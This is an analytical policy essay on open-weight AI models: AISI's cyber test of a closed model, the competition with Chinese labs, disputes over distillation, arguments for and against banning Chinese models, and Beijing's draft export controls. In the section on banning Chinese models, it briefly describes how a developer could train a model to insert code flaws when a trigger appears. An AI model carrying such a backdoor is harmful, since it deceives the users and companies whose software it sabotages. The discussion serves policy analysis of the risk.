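In November 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and its design followed many practices that security experts recommend. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the model extra access at the start.

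If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to do the same between March and June 2027. With the longer lag of 2025, it would be between May and September. It could happen sooner, because OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also solved Zero Energy, so a closed model may have had the skill before November. It could also happen much later if open developers can't repeat the advances of 2026.

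AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what OpenAI's customers can do with them. The results are a better guide to what people could do with an open model of the same ability, since they could remove the safeguards themselves.

Someone who favours restriction would treat March 2027 as a deadline. Until then, a government can still ask a developer to test the model, delay its release or keep the weights private, but afterwards it can only deal with the results. They would argue that the NTIA's condition for acting, that risks have grown, is close to being met, and that if a government waits for proof of serious harm, it will be too late to undo the release.

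Bailey's and Howell's arguments support using those months to prepare. Companies can use the best closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable, and regulators can push hospitals, banks and power companies to do the same. AISI itself calls the lag "preparation time". A restriction in one country would also do little if a developer in another published a similar model.

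Preparation is the more practical plan for attacks like those the NCSC saw in the autumn, because they relied on old weaknesses that organisations know how to fix. It is much less certain to work against a model that can break into a network without obvious weaknesses. The NCSC seems to have drawn a similar distinction. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring advice about good practice, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that frontier progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

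Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes a course between banning open-weight models and leaving them unrestricted. He accepts that these models bring safety problems of their own, but thinks an American ban would make matters worse by leaving the field to less careful developers. He wants Washington to promise payment to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and wants some federal agencies to favour secure American open models when they buy AI. He also argues that the United States is especially well placed to find ways to remove dangerous skills from open models and to build safeguards that are hard to strip out. His plan would keep most of the benefits that Bailey and Howell want to protect, but it depends on methods that still need work. AISI thinks a combination of measures could reduce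 the risk meaningfully, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

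## Open models and the contest with China

Several arguments against American restrictions on open weights depend on the fact that they would not bind developers in China. John Bailey warned in August 2024 that such restrictions would push other countries towards Chinese technology, a danger that lay mostly in the future until January 2025.

### DeepSeek R1 and the chip controls

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. DeepSeek published the weights, free for commercial use, along with a paper on its methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, wrote that R1 put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier" and that this seemed to surprise China's own leaders. American technology shares fell sharply because many investors had assumed only companies with enormous budgets for chips could build such a model.

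The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Evidence since R1's release suggests that the model reflected engineers getting more out of fewer chips rather than a failure of the controls. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, finds that sharing models openly helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. They have still not caught up, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

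Some in Washington thought DeepSeek owed its success to copying. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had used distillation, which here means training its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Just Security cites a disclosure that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs and got around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Ryan Fedasiuk, AEI's China specialist, gives DeepSeek more credit. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, the process in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek had its model try each problem several times and compared the attempts with one another, so it didn't need to train a second model to judge them.

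Fedasiuk still wants to keep advanced chips from China. The summary of his October column, *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026), calls America the world's supplier of advanced computing power and says, "We should export it—just not to China." This position is consistent with his support for open software, because anyone can copy a file and only a few companies can make advanced chips.

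R1 confirmed only part of Bailey's warning. A Chinese company had published a model that people around the world wanted, but Washington had not restricted American open models, and Meta had given away Llama 3.1, its best, only six months earlier. Chinese models spread anyway, so letting American companies publish open models was not enough to keep other countries on American technology.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

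Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it overtook Claude Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models that write the visible parts of websites, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported that many companies already preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones.

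The administration responded within days. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could impose sanctions over the "theft" of American models, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). He said officials were finding "watermarks", or identifying traces, of American models in Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Fable while evading detection. He had already accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of exploiting American models in an April memo, according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

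Copying Fable probably doesn't explain most of what K3 can do. Training a model of K3's size takes months, and because of the government's shutdown order in June, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks when K3 came out. Moonshot could still have used Fable's outputs to improve a nearly finished model, and it had much longer to copy older versions of Claude.

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, while the administration was considering barring American companies from running Chinese models. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked Washington to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to address unlawful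 copying through targeted laws that leave ordinary distillation alone.

The letter never mentions China, which made it easier for companies with opposite interests to sign. Replit, which sells coding tools, gains from cheap models wherever they come from, while Reflection makes American open models that compete with Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said more bluntly that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price.

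### Distillation and fraud

Fedasiuk published his article ten days after the letter. He shares the hawks' distrust of Chinese laboratories but agrees with the signatories about distillation. To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the replies and trains a second model to produce similar ones. He writes that every AI laboratory does this, and that American companies do it to their own models.

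He also thinks a ban on the technique would be unenforceable, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even if a ban worked, it would protect two or three leading companies and hurt every other developer.

He also argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. He cites DeepSeek's work on R1 and Moonshot's own advances in "agent swarming", in which many AI agents work on a task together. A crackdown on distillation would therefore slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them.

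A rough calculation supports him. By February 2026 Anthropic had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. If each reply averaged 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be about 7 billion, less than a thousandth of the roughly 10 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. But a stronger model's step-by-step answers are unusually valuable training text, and Fedasiuk accepts that they help Chinese laboratories begin to develop reasoning in their own models.

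Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, likewise wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, warns that even partial help from distillation can let China lock in the gains from each American model just as AI begins to speed up AI research. How much a few months' help matters depends on whether AI will speed up research in this way.

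Fedasiuk wants to punish fraud. Anthropic linked the Moonshot exchanges to hundreds of fake accounts, and in June it told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had carried out the largest such campaign against the company so far. He argues that American laws on computer fraud and wire fraud already cover this conduct. He avoids calling it intellectual property theft, because US copyright requires a human author, and prefers trade secret law. He says the secret is the behaviour that shows up across millions of answers, rather than any single answer.

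The trade secret argument has a weakness because the law protects only owners who take reasonable steps to keep their secrets. In its defense, Moonshot could quote Fedasiuk himself, who calls access to American models "embarrassingly porous" and says hobbyists got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release.

In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses Washington of a double standard for calling training on the world's writing fair use and training on the outputs of American models an attack. Fedasiuk had already answered a similar complaint by noting that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, while no court can make Moonshot pay anything. That is a good point about unequal enforcement, but it doesn't show that copying a model's answers is worse than copying a book. Fedasiuk's case doesn't need to show this if the offence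 is running fake accounts.

He proposes that a government body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, learn to verify accusations independently, because so far the evidence has come from the companies making them. Washington would then sanction laboratories caught in large-scale fraud. AI services would also have to carry a "nutrition label" disclosing which model they are built on and where they process users' data, so that customers could weigh the risks of Chinese models.

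Fedasiuk distinguishes between punishing a lab and banning its model, but the two can overlap. Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would restrict what American companies could sell to the lab, and Americans could still use K3. But he also mentions restricting deployment through American cloud companies, which would amount to a ban for most businesses because they can't run a model of K3's size themselves.

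He would also spend public money on American open models. The Pentagon could promise to buy services based on them, and a national programme could supply computing power on condition that the resulting models have permissive licences. He cites an estimate of $2.6 billion over six years for that programme, not including any extra funding for open weights. This is a fairly interventionist plan for a scholar at a free-market think tank. Jamison and Yu's finding that the benefits of openness come mostly in the long run also raises the problem that the government might pay for releases that companies would have made anyway.

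Fedasiuk also complains that free Chinese models undercut American companies in markets where price matters, but free American models would undercut Anthropic and OpenAI too. He accepts this, writing that Washington should protect them from theft but not from competition. To be consistent, he can object to the fraud or to the influence China gains, but not to the low price.

In October Fedasiuk returned to the subject in *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026). The headline seems to condemn distillation, which he had defended in August, but the summary refers to tools to counter "China's AI extraction", a phrase close to his earlier term for fraudulent distillation. Both pieces call for the administration to use powers it already has. Their agreement doesn't indicate a wider consensus at AEI, since he wrote both.

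### How widely people use Chinese models

Fedasiuk also says in his August article that Chinese open models account for "the majority of global AI workloads". He links to a report of a 60% market share, which is a much narrower claim.

Similar figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported on its traffic in February. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives about the same share for American businesses there. Both figures omit some use of American models, by people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and some use of Chinese models, by anyone who runs them on private machines. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and they are more likely than most customers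 to choose a cheap model.

A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the July letter, found a lower share in 2025. Across 100 trillion tokens, the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. TechStory describes this both as a share of open-source use and as a share of all use, while ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* describes it as a share of all use. The study measured activity on OpenRouter, so it is best read as an earlier point in the same rise, not as a competing estimate of worldwide use.

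Anthropic handled only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of the spending, according to an analysis that Fortune (2026) cited in August. Its tokens cost about seven times as much, on average, as everyone else's. Customers seem to use cheap models for routine work and pay much more for hard jobs.

Luong uses a different measure, the more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that developers had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. This shows how widely developers build on Chinese weights, but not how much anyone uses the resulting models. Together, the figures show that Chinese models have become a normal choice for developers who care about price, though none of them supports a claim about most of the world's AI. Llama, which once dominated open models, has fallen below 1% of the traffic in Fortune's account.

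### Whether to ban Chinese models

That popularity is part of what worries people who want a ban. Fedasiuk opposes a ban but takes their security fears seriously. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger, such as a request to write code for a certain company, causes it to insert a flaw. Outsiders who have only the weights may never discover this. Users' data may also pass through servers subject to China's intelligence law, though not when a company runs the model on its own machines.

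Restrictions on Chinese models would be difficult to enforce. Kristy Loke, a researcher quoted in eWeek, contrasts the models with the Huawei 5G equipment that Washington restricted in 2018. Customs officers can stop equipment at a port, but they cannot stop a download. Startups have also spent months writing software around particular Chinese models and would have to redo much of it. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether the government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

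A ban that some people evade could still achieve some of what the hawks want. Criminals would ignore it, but cloud companies and large businesses would mostly obey, and a hidden flaw would endanger their software most. A ban is therefore much easier to justify as protection against sabotage and dependence on China than as protection against misuse.

Matthew Petti makes the libertarian objection in a November 2026 Reason article, *China Has Become an Excuse To Crack Down on AI Freedom*. He argues that China hawks and AI safety activists are joining forces to stop people running the models they choose on their own computers. He compares this with the early 1990s, when the US government treated encryption as a military technology and tried to stop Americans from "exporting" it over the internet. He also recalls that an executive at Microsoft, which signed the July 2026 letter, called open-source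 software an "intellectual-property destroyer" in 2001.

The encryption comparison is partly fair. Officials also warned that encryption would benefit criminals, and it became an ordinary part of online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects its user, while a capable model can help its user attack someone else.

Petti's two groups also want different things. He reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied pushing for a ban on Chinese models and called for "mandatory safety testing" before any model's release. The testing would apply to American models too, and Chinese models that passed could be released. A ban on Chinese models would block even harmless ones and do nothing about dangerous American models. Both policies would limit what people can run, as Petti says, but someone could reasonably support the testing and oppose the ban.

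### If Beijing closes its models

China may restrict its open models before Washington does. According to the summary of Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (1 October 2026), China's most powerful models "are unlikely to remain freely downloadable".

He had some evidence. In July, according to The Wire China, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. Nine days later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also asked for security and control in that speech, and concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*,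 had warned the previous December that government support for open models might not last.

Two weeks after Fedasiuk's forecast, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the controls cover the leading models. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

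The draft falls short of what Fedasiuk predicted. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download that same month. But officials can still refuse a licence, even under the simplified process. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is keeping the supply open for now while making clear that it can shut it off.

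If China did close its best models, Bailey's argument from competition would lose much of its force. Countries that could not get strong American open weights could no longer turn to equally strong Chinese ones. American safety restrictions would also be more effective, because Chinese laboratories would be less likely to publish a substitute a few months later. The two governments can already discuss such things through a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, both of which they set up in September.

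The commercial case for American open models would probably get stronger. Companies that had built products on K3 could keep their copies, but they would want a successor, and Meta or Reflection could supply one without competing against a free Chinese model. But Washington would have less reason to subsidise Meta and Reflection if their main competitors had left the market.

Closure could also worsen one of the hawks' worries. The Chinese draft exempts access through apps, websites and APIs, so Chinese companies could keep selling access to their models without releasing the weights. A foreign business that now runs Chinese weights on its own servers would then have to send its data to the developer to use the newest model.
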